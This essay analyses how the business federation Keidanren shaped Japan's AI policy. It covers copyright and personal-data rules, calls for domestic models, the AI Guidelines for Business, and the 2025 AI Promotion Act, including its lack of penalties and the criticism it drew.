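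The code gives Keidanren most of what it asked for on behalf of AI companies in 2023, including an opt-out through robots.txt that puts no legal burden on developers. It creates no system for paying rights holders, though some of that may come from other measures. *Japan’s 2026 IP plan moves AI copyright, piracy battles into growth strategy* (Sekiguchi, 2026) reported that the government's yearly intellectual property plan also provides for work on stronger civil remedies and collective enforcement of rights.

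Fukui Kensaku, another lawyer on the panel, feared that Japanese companies would comply while the large foreign ones got by with empty explanations. He thought a small change in the law might make the code far more effective. According to Jiji Press' *Japan Govt Urges AI Firms to Disclose Learning Data* (2026), Onoda Kimi, the minister responsible, said the government would consider further measures depending on the situation.

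### Personal data

Keidanren has been more cautious about personal data than about copyright. In June 2023 it said only that personal information in training data and AI outputs needed further discussion. That October it proposed that companies start by sharing non-personal data, such as factory data, because this raises fewer problems. For personal data it favoured "secure computing", techniques that let organisations analyse data together without showing it to one another. It also asked the government to keep reviewing the law as technology changed.

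Japan's data protection law generally requires a company to get a person's consent before passing their data to another company or collecting sensitive details such as medical history. This makes it hard for a hospital group to help train a diagnostic model on a million old records, because many of the patients will be impossible to reach. The regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission, has to review the law about every three years. In the latest review, it considered administrative fines, which it could impose on a company without a criminal prosecution. Business groups, including Keidanren, opposed the fines. The government had planned to submit a revision in 2025 but did not.

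The bill that followed in 2026 pairs the fines with a waiver that companies wanted. Some AI development would no longer require consent, on the reasoning that a developer who extracts only general patterns has little effect on any one person. The combination makes sense because people who can no longer refuse depend on the developer to keep to the permitted purpose, and the threat of a fine gives it a reason to do so. Business groups that want the waiver without the fines are asking the public simply to trust developers to comply.

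### The case for Japanese AI

Keidanren first argued for domestic AI on the basis of language. In 2023 it said that developers had trained most generative models on English text, so the models could not reach their full potential in Japan. It wanted public research institutes and companies to pool their data in a large Japanese-language database. The language argument has weakened because the leading American models now write fluent Japanese. These models may still have little information about a Japanese factory or hospital, but a company can supply that to a foreign model too.

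The argument about supply has held up better. A company that relies on one foreign model is exposed if the supplier raises its prices, withdraws the service or comes under new export rules. Keidanren therefore asked the government to help secure GPUs, the chips used to train AI, to consider making key components in Japan, and to look at domestic cloud services as an alternative to foreign ones. It also wanted public money for supercomputers and research. Keidanren also doubted that Japan could lead in writing international rules for AI without advanced models of its own.

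In November 2024 the government announced more than 10 trillion yen in public support for AI and semiconductors by fiscal 2030. Much of that is for chips, so the total is a poor measure of spending on Japanese AI models. The government has also helped Japanese model developers pay for computing power since earlier in 2024.

Keidanren accepts that Japan is behind in AI, which is the obvious objection to building domestic models. In 2023 it said that Japan lagged far behind in foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which others build. In May 2026 it called the overwhelming American and Chinese lead in AI an undeniable fact. In 2023 it proposed spreading limited resources across generative AI and fields where Japan was strong, such as image recognition. That is sensible for industry, but Japan would still depend on foreign models, which worries Keidanren. A second-rate domestic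 model could still be useful as a backup or for secret government work, but Keidanren has not made that narrower argument.

### The May 2026 strategy

Keidanren's latest long-term plan, *科学技術立国戦略*, covers science and technology as a whole. In it, Keidanren does not ask for a Japanese foundation model or discuss copyright. It wants public and private research spending to reach 5% of GDP, up from 3.42% in 2023, and 50 trillion yen a year by 2040. Companies already do nearly 80% of Japan's research by value, so much of the increase would have to come from Keidanren's members. They promise to invest more, including in basic research, but the strategy does not commit any of them to an amount.

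Keidanren's emphasis on AI has moved to robots. It published a separate proposal on AI-equipped robots in March 2026 and sees them as a field where Japan can still lead. It wants to extend their use from factories to logistics, construction, nursing care and disaster response. It also asks the government to review rules that assume a human will do the work, and to write "guardrail" rules that list what is forbidden and allow the rest. This is more specific than its call for guardrails in 2023. Such a list works less well for new machines than for those whose dangers are familiar, because regulators can forbid only what they have thought of.

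Keidanren also wants competition law to take more account of global markets, so that Japanese companies can pool money, staff and technology to compete with much larger American rivals. In 2023 it asked for curbs on dominant AI and platform companies. Together, these requests would restrain large foreign companies while giving Japanese companies more room to combine.

Several smaller requests support the same programme:

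- **Start-ups:** Keidanren wants a second five-year government plan to follow the one adopted in November 2022, with more public purchasing from start-ups, including for defence.
- **Economic security:** It describes defence investment as a strategic means of advancing technology, and asks for clearer rules on handling sensitive information so that universities and companies can take part.
- **Energy:** It wants the state agency NEDO, which by law cannot fund nuclear technology, to support fusion and new reactors. The strategy does not connect this to the electricity needs of data centres.
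- **Skills:** Citing industry ministry estimates, it warns that by 2040 Japan will be short of about 1.2 million science graduates and 2.6 million workers in jobs such as manufacturing, construction and services.

To attract more people into research, Keidanren wants to double the stipends of selected doctoral students, who now receive 227,000 yen a month, compared with about 353,000 for a company researcher in their mid-twenties. Keidanren also wants schools to spend less time on memorising and routine exercises, which AI can do, and more on asking questions and working with others.

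The strategy is franker about the dangers of technology than Keidanren's earlier papers on AI. It mentions discrimination in hiring, lost jobs, weaker critical thinking, and confusion over who is responsible when a medical AI makes a mistake. In response, it proposes more philosophy, more research in the humanities and continued debate. But Keidanren says Japan should consider legally binding rules for gene editing in human embryos and experiments that make viruses more dangerous. It thus accepts that soft law may not be enough for some technologies, but does not explain why it doesn't suggest the same for any of the AI risks on the same page.

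## How far did Keidanren shape Japan's AI guidelines and AI law?

Keidanren twice got the soft law it wanted for AI, first in the AI Guidelines for Business of April 2024 and then, a year later, in an AI Promotion Act without penalties. It commented on the guidelines and had a seat on the panel that prepared the Act. But the economy ministry had publicly opposed binding rules for AI in general by January 2022, and many other companies and lobby groups wanted much the same thing.

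### The AI Guidelines for Business

The communications and economy ministries wrote the guidelines by merging three older sets, on developing AI (2017), using AI (2019) and governing it inside companies (2022). Each ministry had an expert council. Sudo Osamu, who had chaired the government's 2018 council on AI principles, led one and Watanabe Toshiya of the University of Tokyo led the other, according to the ministries' call for comments. The economy ministry's council included people from Preferred Networks, IBM Japan and consumer groups, according to its membership list. Officials also consulted about 100 outsiders, including company staff, researchers and civic groups, according to the communications ministry.

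Keidanren was one of 47 organisations that commented on the draft between 20 January and 19 February 2024. Together they sent 441 comments, and individuals sent another 3,506, according to the ministries' published replies. Keidanren's participation alone does not show that it changed the text.

The guidelines support voluntary efforts and give separate guidance to developers, providers and users, which fits Keidanren's 2023 requests. But the ministries had been writing separate guidelines for developing and using AI since the 2010s, and their preference for voluntary rules also predated those requests. In 経済産業省's *「AI原則実践のためのガバナンス・ガイドライン ver. 1.0」の意見募集に寄せられた御意見について* (2022), officials told someone who had asked why anybody would follow guidelines without legal force that AI was still developing and its risks varied with its use, so binding rules across all sectors were not appropriate for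 the time being. Keidanren had been making that argument since 2019 and may have helped to persuade them, but its 2023 papers came too late to have done so.

Even non-binding guidelines worried some businesses. In its February 2024 comments, the younger business lobby 新経連 withheld its final opinion because it wanted to see whether the guidelines would become excessive regulation in practice.

### The binding law that the ruling party considered

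That same month, advisers to the LDP's AI project team proposed something much stricter. Four lawyers and a law professor, Tonomura Keiji, Okada Jun, Ikugai Naoto and colleagues (2024), drafted the outline of a law for developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems. The government would designate developers by the size and purpose of their models. Each would then have seven duties, which the drafters adapted from voluntary commitments by American companies:

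- test models for safety in high-risk areas, using both its own staff and outsiders
- share information about risks with the government and other companies
- invest in security to protect unreleased model weights
- have third parties look for and report vulnerabilities
- tell users when content comes from generative AI
- publish what its models can and cannot do
- research the risks to society

Companies or industry bodies would write the detailed standards. Developers would report regularly to the government or a third party. The government could publish its assessment, demand corrections, inspect premises, and impose financial and criminal penalties. The drafters left the level of these penalties open.

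The drafters worried that Japan would be the only major economy without such a law. If an American model caused harm, its developer would answer first to regulators in Washington and Brussels, because they could punish it, and the Japanese government would get less information, and get it later. The software lobby BSA, whose members include large American companies, supported the draft's aims and welcomed the role it gave to industry (BSA 2024).

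The government set up the AI System Study Group in July 2024 to consider whether Japan needed a law. Matsuo Yutaka, an AI researcher at the University of Tokyo, chaired the 14-member group. Its members included Tonomura and Ikugai, and Okada sat on the AI Strategy Council above it. All three had argued for binding duties.

Prime Minister Kishida Fumio closed the first meeting, on 2 August, with four principles that pointed to a milder approach than the LDP draft. He said measures should match the size of the risk but start from guidelines. 内閣府's *AI戦略会議（第11回）・AI制度研究会（第1回）合同会議 議事要旨* (2024) also records an unnamed member's proposed compromise, in which model developers would report regularly on their risk management and tell the government about serious incidents. Another member thought hard law should be restrained for now, but had noticed that foreign companies lost interest in the guidelines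 when they heard there was no penalty.

The panel then heard 15 witnesses, including nine companies but no consumer groups, trade unions or organisations of copyright holders. On 10 September the AI company ABEJA argued for relying on existing law and soft law, with rules for particular uses. Preferred Networks said that the market would eliminate unethical AI, and that foreign developers would not hand over security information even if Japanese law required it. One member concluded that businesses mostly wanted soft law, according to 内閣府's *第3回 AI制度研究会 議事要旨* (2024).

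Two days later, NTT asked for soft law first, with hard law only where actual cases of harm showed a need. Google also preferred to fill gaps in existing law. Microsoft, by contrast, wanted to require developers of the riskiest models to notify the government, and proposed licences for the computing infrastructure behind those models, as 内閣府's *第4回 AI制度研究会 議事要旨* (2024) records.

By December the panel's draft report contained neither penalties nor a regular reporting duty for developers. The government would issue guidelines, collect information with companies' cooperation, investigate serious incidents and give advice. In the final version, AI戦略会議・AI制度研究会's *中間とりまとめ* (2025), the panel wanted legal regulation only where voluntary efforts could not be expected to work. It argued that Japanese companies take the law so seriously that a new rule could put them off developing AI. This argument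 supports care in regulating Japanese companies, but it is a weak reason for leniency towards foreign developers, which supply much of the generative AI used in Japan. The electronics association JEITA made this point in its comments on the draft.

### Keidanren's seat on the panel

Naganuma Miho of NEC represented Keidanren, where she led the international strategy working group of the Committee on Digital Economy. Two other members worked for Fujitsu and NTT, which both have vice-chairs at Keidanren, two came from technology associations, and one represented consumers. Kitano Hiroaki of Sony, who had led Keidanren's AI principles task force in 2018, sat on the AI Strategy Council.

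The best direct evidence of Keidanren's views comes from a joint meeting of the two bodies on 26 December 2024, with Prime Minister Ishiba Shigeru present. One member argued for relying first on existing laws and soft law, then identifying the risks these did not cover in each industry, and only then debating hard law. The member wanted the government to set overall goals and leave the details to industry, said the draft reflected this thinking, and praised its ample consideration for companies.

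内閣府's *AI戦略会議（第12回）・AI制度研究会（第6回）合同会議 議事要旨* (2024) does not name the speaker. It was probably Naganuma, because the speaker also asked the government to listen to "the business world" (経済界), and she was the only member representing a general business federation. 内閣府's *AI戦略会議（第13回）・AI制度研究会（第7回）合同会議 議事要旨* (2025) records that at the next joint meeting, on 4 February 2025, someone supported the report "as the business world" and spoke of an "AI Powered" society. That is a favourite Keidanren phrase, and an unnamed member had also used it in August.

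The panel had also met by itself on the morning of 26 December. 内閣府's *第5回 AI制度研究会 議事要旨* (2024), which again leaves out the speakers' names, records one member saying that industry was watching incident reporting most closely. It also records remarks that any duties should be clear and no wider than necessary, and that penalties at this first stage would leave everyone preoccupied with the details of the duties.

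Keidanren had access and very probably liked the draft, but praise for a finished draft does not show who shaped it. JEITA's influence is clearer, though tiny. At its request, officials added a sentence on AI's expected help with scientific discovery and human creativity.

### What business asked for and what the Act does

The government based its bill on the panel's report, as minister Kiuchi Minoru said in 内閣府's *第14回 ＡＩ戦略会議 議事要旨* (2025). The lower house passed it in April 2025 and the upper house on 28 May, with opposition votes, according to Yeni Şafak's *Japan passes AI law targeting misuse risks* (2025). The table compares the Act with what the December speaker and companies that commented on the panel's draft requested.

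| Point | What business wanted | What the Act does | Does it go further? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation | Voluntary supply of information, with a legal duty at most for serious harm | Requires companies to cooperate with government measures | Yes, though without a fine |
| Penalties | None, at least at first | Sets none | No |
| Investigation and guidance | Clearly defined inquiries that protect trade secrets | Provides for study of cases in which AI infringes people's rights or interests, and for guidance to companies | Yes, since it is not confined to serious incidents |
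| Headquarters | Coordination across ministries, with companies' views taken in | Creates a headquarters of all ministers under the prime minister, which prepares a Basic Plan | No |
| Review | Rules flexible enough to follow the technology | Provides for a review and further measures if necessary | Possibly, since a review could bring stricter rules |

The duty to cooperate is the clearest departure from what business wanted. Japanese Law Translation's *Outline of the Act on Promotion of Research and Development* says business operators "shall cooperate". Yeni Şafak reported that the authorities can name companies linked to criminal uses of AI, so a company that refuses to cooperate may face bad publicity. This probably matters more to a Japanese bank, which deals with ministries every week, than to a developer in California.

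In passing a general AI law, Japan also went beyond the December speaker's plan to look for gaps industry by industry first. Fujitsu had likewise asked the panel not to take a new law for granted. The Act applies across the economy, but it requires so little of companies that few had reason to oppose it.

### Other explanations

The main question is why the binding duties in the LDP draft disappeared between February and December 2024. One reason is that the ministries already preferred guidelines, a preference Kishida had repeated before the panel heard any witnesses. Politicians also had their own reasons. The digital minister, Taira Masaaki, cited the LDP project team's ambition to make Japan the world's most "AI-friendly" country. But the same team's advisers had written the strict draft, so the party evidently had conflicting aims.

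A reporting duty was under consideration in August, most of the companies at the September hearings argued against new rules, and the duty was gone by December. This timing suggests that business as a whole had some effect. Keidanren's influence is impossible to separate from that of ABEJA, Preferred Networks and NTT, which had all made a similar case in their own names.

American policy probably mattered less at this stage than it seems to in hindsight. President Trump revoked his predecessor's AI order on 20 January 2025, more than three weeks after the panel published its draft, and officials said their later revisions did not alter its substance. But he had won the election in November, so officials could anticipate the change. The revocation did weaken the LDP drafters' argument that Japan was the odd one out.

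The government's fear of falling behind is easier to document. Its outline of the bill opens by saying that Japan lags in developing and using AI. The outline puts private AI investment in 2023 at about $0.7 billion in Japan, twelfth in the world, against $67.2 billion in the United States. Only 9% of Japanese individuals used generative AI, compared with 46% of Americans and 56% of Chinese. These figures gave the government a reason to promote AI even without Keidanren's lobbying.

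### How the other lobbies differed

Neither Keidanren nor Keizai Doyukai, an association that executives join as individuals, appears among the 38 organisations that commented on the panel's draft. Keidanren could speak at the panel's meetings, and several of its members, including NEC, Hitachi and Fujitsu, sent their own comments. Keizai Doyukai had no seat on the panel.

新経済連盟 wanted soft law, with as little hard law as possible. Its *「AI戦略会議・AI制度研究会 中間とりまとめ（案）」に対する意見書* (2025), signed by Mikitani Hiroshi, supported measures to make AI safer because unreliable quality was discouraging companies from using it. It opposed penalties but accepted that the law might impose some duties. It also asked the government to consider requiring AI services to tell users that they are dealing with AI.

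JEITA said that any new law should concentrate on risks that existing statutes don't cover. The panel had matched each risk of AI with the statutes that deal with it, and had found none for people losing control of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI as capable as humans across many tasks. Keidanren's 2023 strategy had not addressed gaps of this kind.

BSA concentrated on limiting checks and disclosure. It preferred companies' own assessments of high-risk uses to outside certification, and warned against forcing developers to reveal training data or report incidents too broadly. Two days after the Act passed, BSA (2025) congratulated Japan on it.

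### The critics and their answer

On 26 December, the member who spoke for consumers described false shopping sites, automated phishing and investment scams that use deepfakes (AI-made fakes of real people), and called for strict legal regulation of fraud, arguing that AI was developing much faster than the law. Another member criticised companies that use AI to screen job applicants without evidence that it works. This member said that international principles Japan had promoted entitle people to challenge such decisions, but that Japanese recruiters did not appear to follow them.

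Many members of the public wanted more than guidelines. The panel received 4,557 comments on its draft, 4,217 of them from 1,868 individuals, according to the study group secretariat's summary (2025). They asked for penalties, disclosure of training data and labels on AI-generated content, and some objected that the panel had not heard from the people whose work is used to train the models. Officials added examples of what the future guidelines might contain, such as steps to reduce harmful output, but did not add penalties.

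A survey by the accounting firm KPMG is better evidence of public opinion than comments sent to a ministry, because people who write to a ministry about AI are rarely typical. In the survey, 77% of Japanese respondents said AI needed regulation, and only 13% thought existing rules made it safe to use, the lowest share among 17 countries. The government used both figures to argue for its bill. They support having a law but are harder to reconcile with one that lacks penalties, although wanting regulation could mean wanting fines, safety tests or just clearer rules.

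Some scholars have continued to press for more. Nakayama Keita (2025) of Waseda University used the Act as a case study of underlying problems in Japan's science and technology law. In September 2025, Ikugai, one of the LDP drafters, asked for a specific code of conduct for developers of large models, which would bring back part of the 2024 draft as soft law.

Defenders reply that existing law can already be used against the misuse of AI. Police in Japan have used ordinary criminal law against people who put celebrities' faces into pornographic videos, wrote a computer virus with generative AI, or used an invented woman to swindle money. Matsuo rejected the choice between hard and soft law as too simple, since the government would gain some power to investigate and could respond quickly. The panel also argued that a statutory duty influences companies even without a penalty.

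This answer is convincing for fraud, where a prosecutor can charge the swindler, but less so for dangerous models, because criminal law applies after the harm and does not require developers to test their models beforehand. The first foreign developer to refuse a request for information will show how well the duty to cooperate works.

### After the Act

The closest thing on record to a Keidanren verdict on the Act is the business speaker's support for the report in February 2025, before there was a bill. The Act came fully into force on 1 September, and a new expert panel met on 19 September to discuss the Basic Plan. Naganuma was a member, and her remarks were similar to Keidanren's positions, but they cannot be attributed to Keidanren because the minutes list her only under NEC. She asked for rules that work without overburdening companies, are based on international frameworks and avoid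 needless overlap between guidelines. The heads of younger AI companies now had seats too, including Okada Yosuke of ABEJA and Ito Ren of Sakana AI.

The cabinet adopted the first AI Basic Plan in December 2025. Kiuchi had told the panel that Japan should first get people using AI and then mount a "counter-offensive" in developing it. The emphasis on use and growth suits Keidanren, but it also follows from the purpose of the Act. The law firm White & Case (2026) described the Act as no great departure from Japan's earlier soft-law policy.

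Kiuchi also promised to review the plan at least once a year for the time being. In early 2026 the Cabinet Office collected examples of rules that obstruct AI or work poorly, in line with the 2026 revision's theme of institutional reform. The Japan Association of New Economy (新経連) replied in March 2026, beginning with a member company's system for predicting the behavioural symptoms of dementia, which the association said was about 80% accurate.

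The next update of the AI Guidelines for Business, due in March 2027, will cover AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. If an agent orders the wrong goods through another company's website, the agent's developer, its provider and the company using it may each have had some control over the mistake. Keidanren's call for shared responsibility does not settle which of them should pay.
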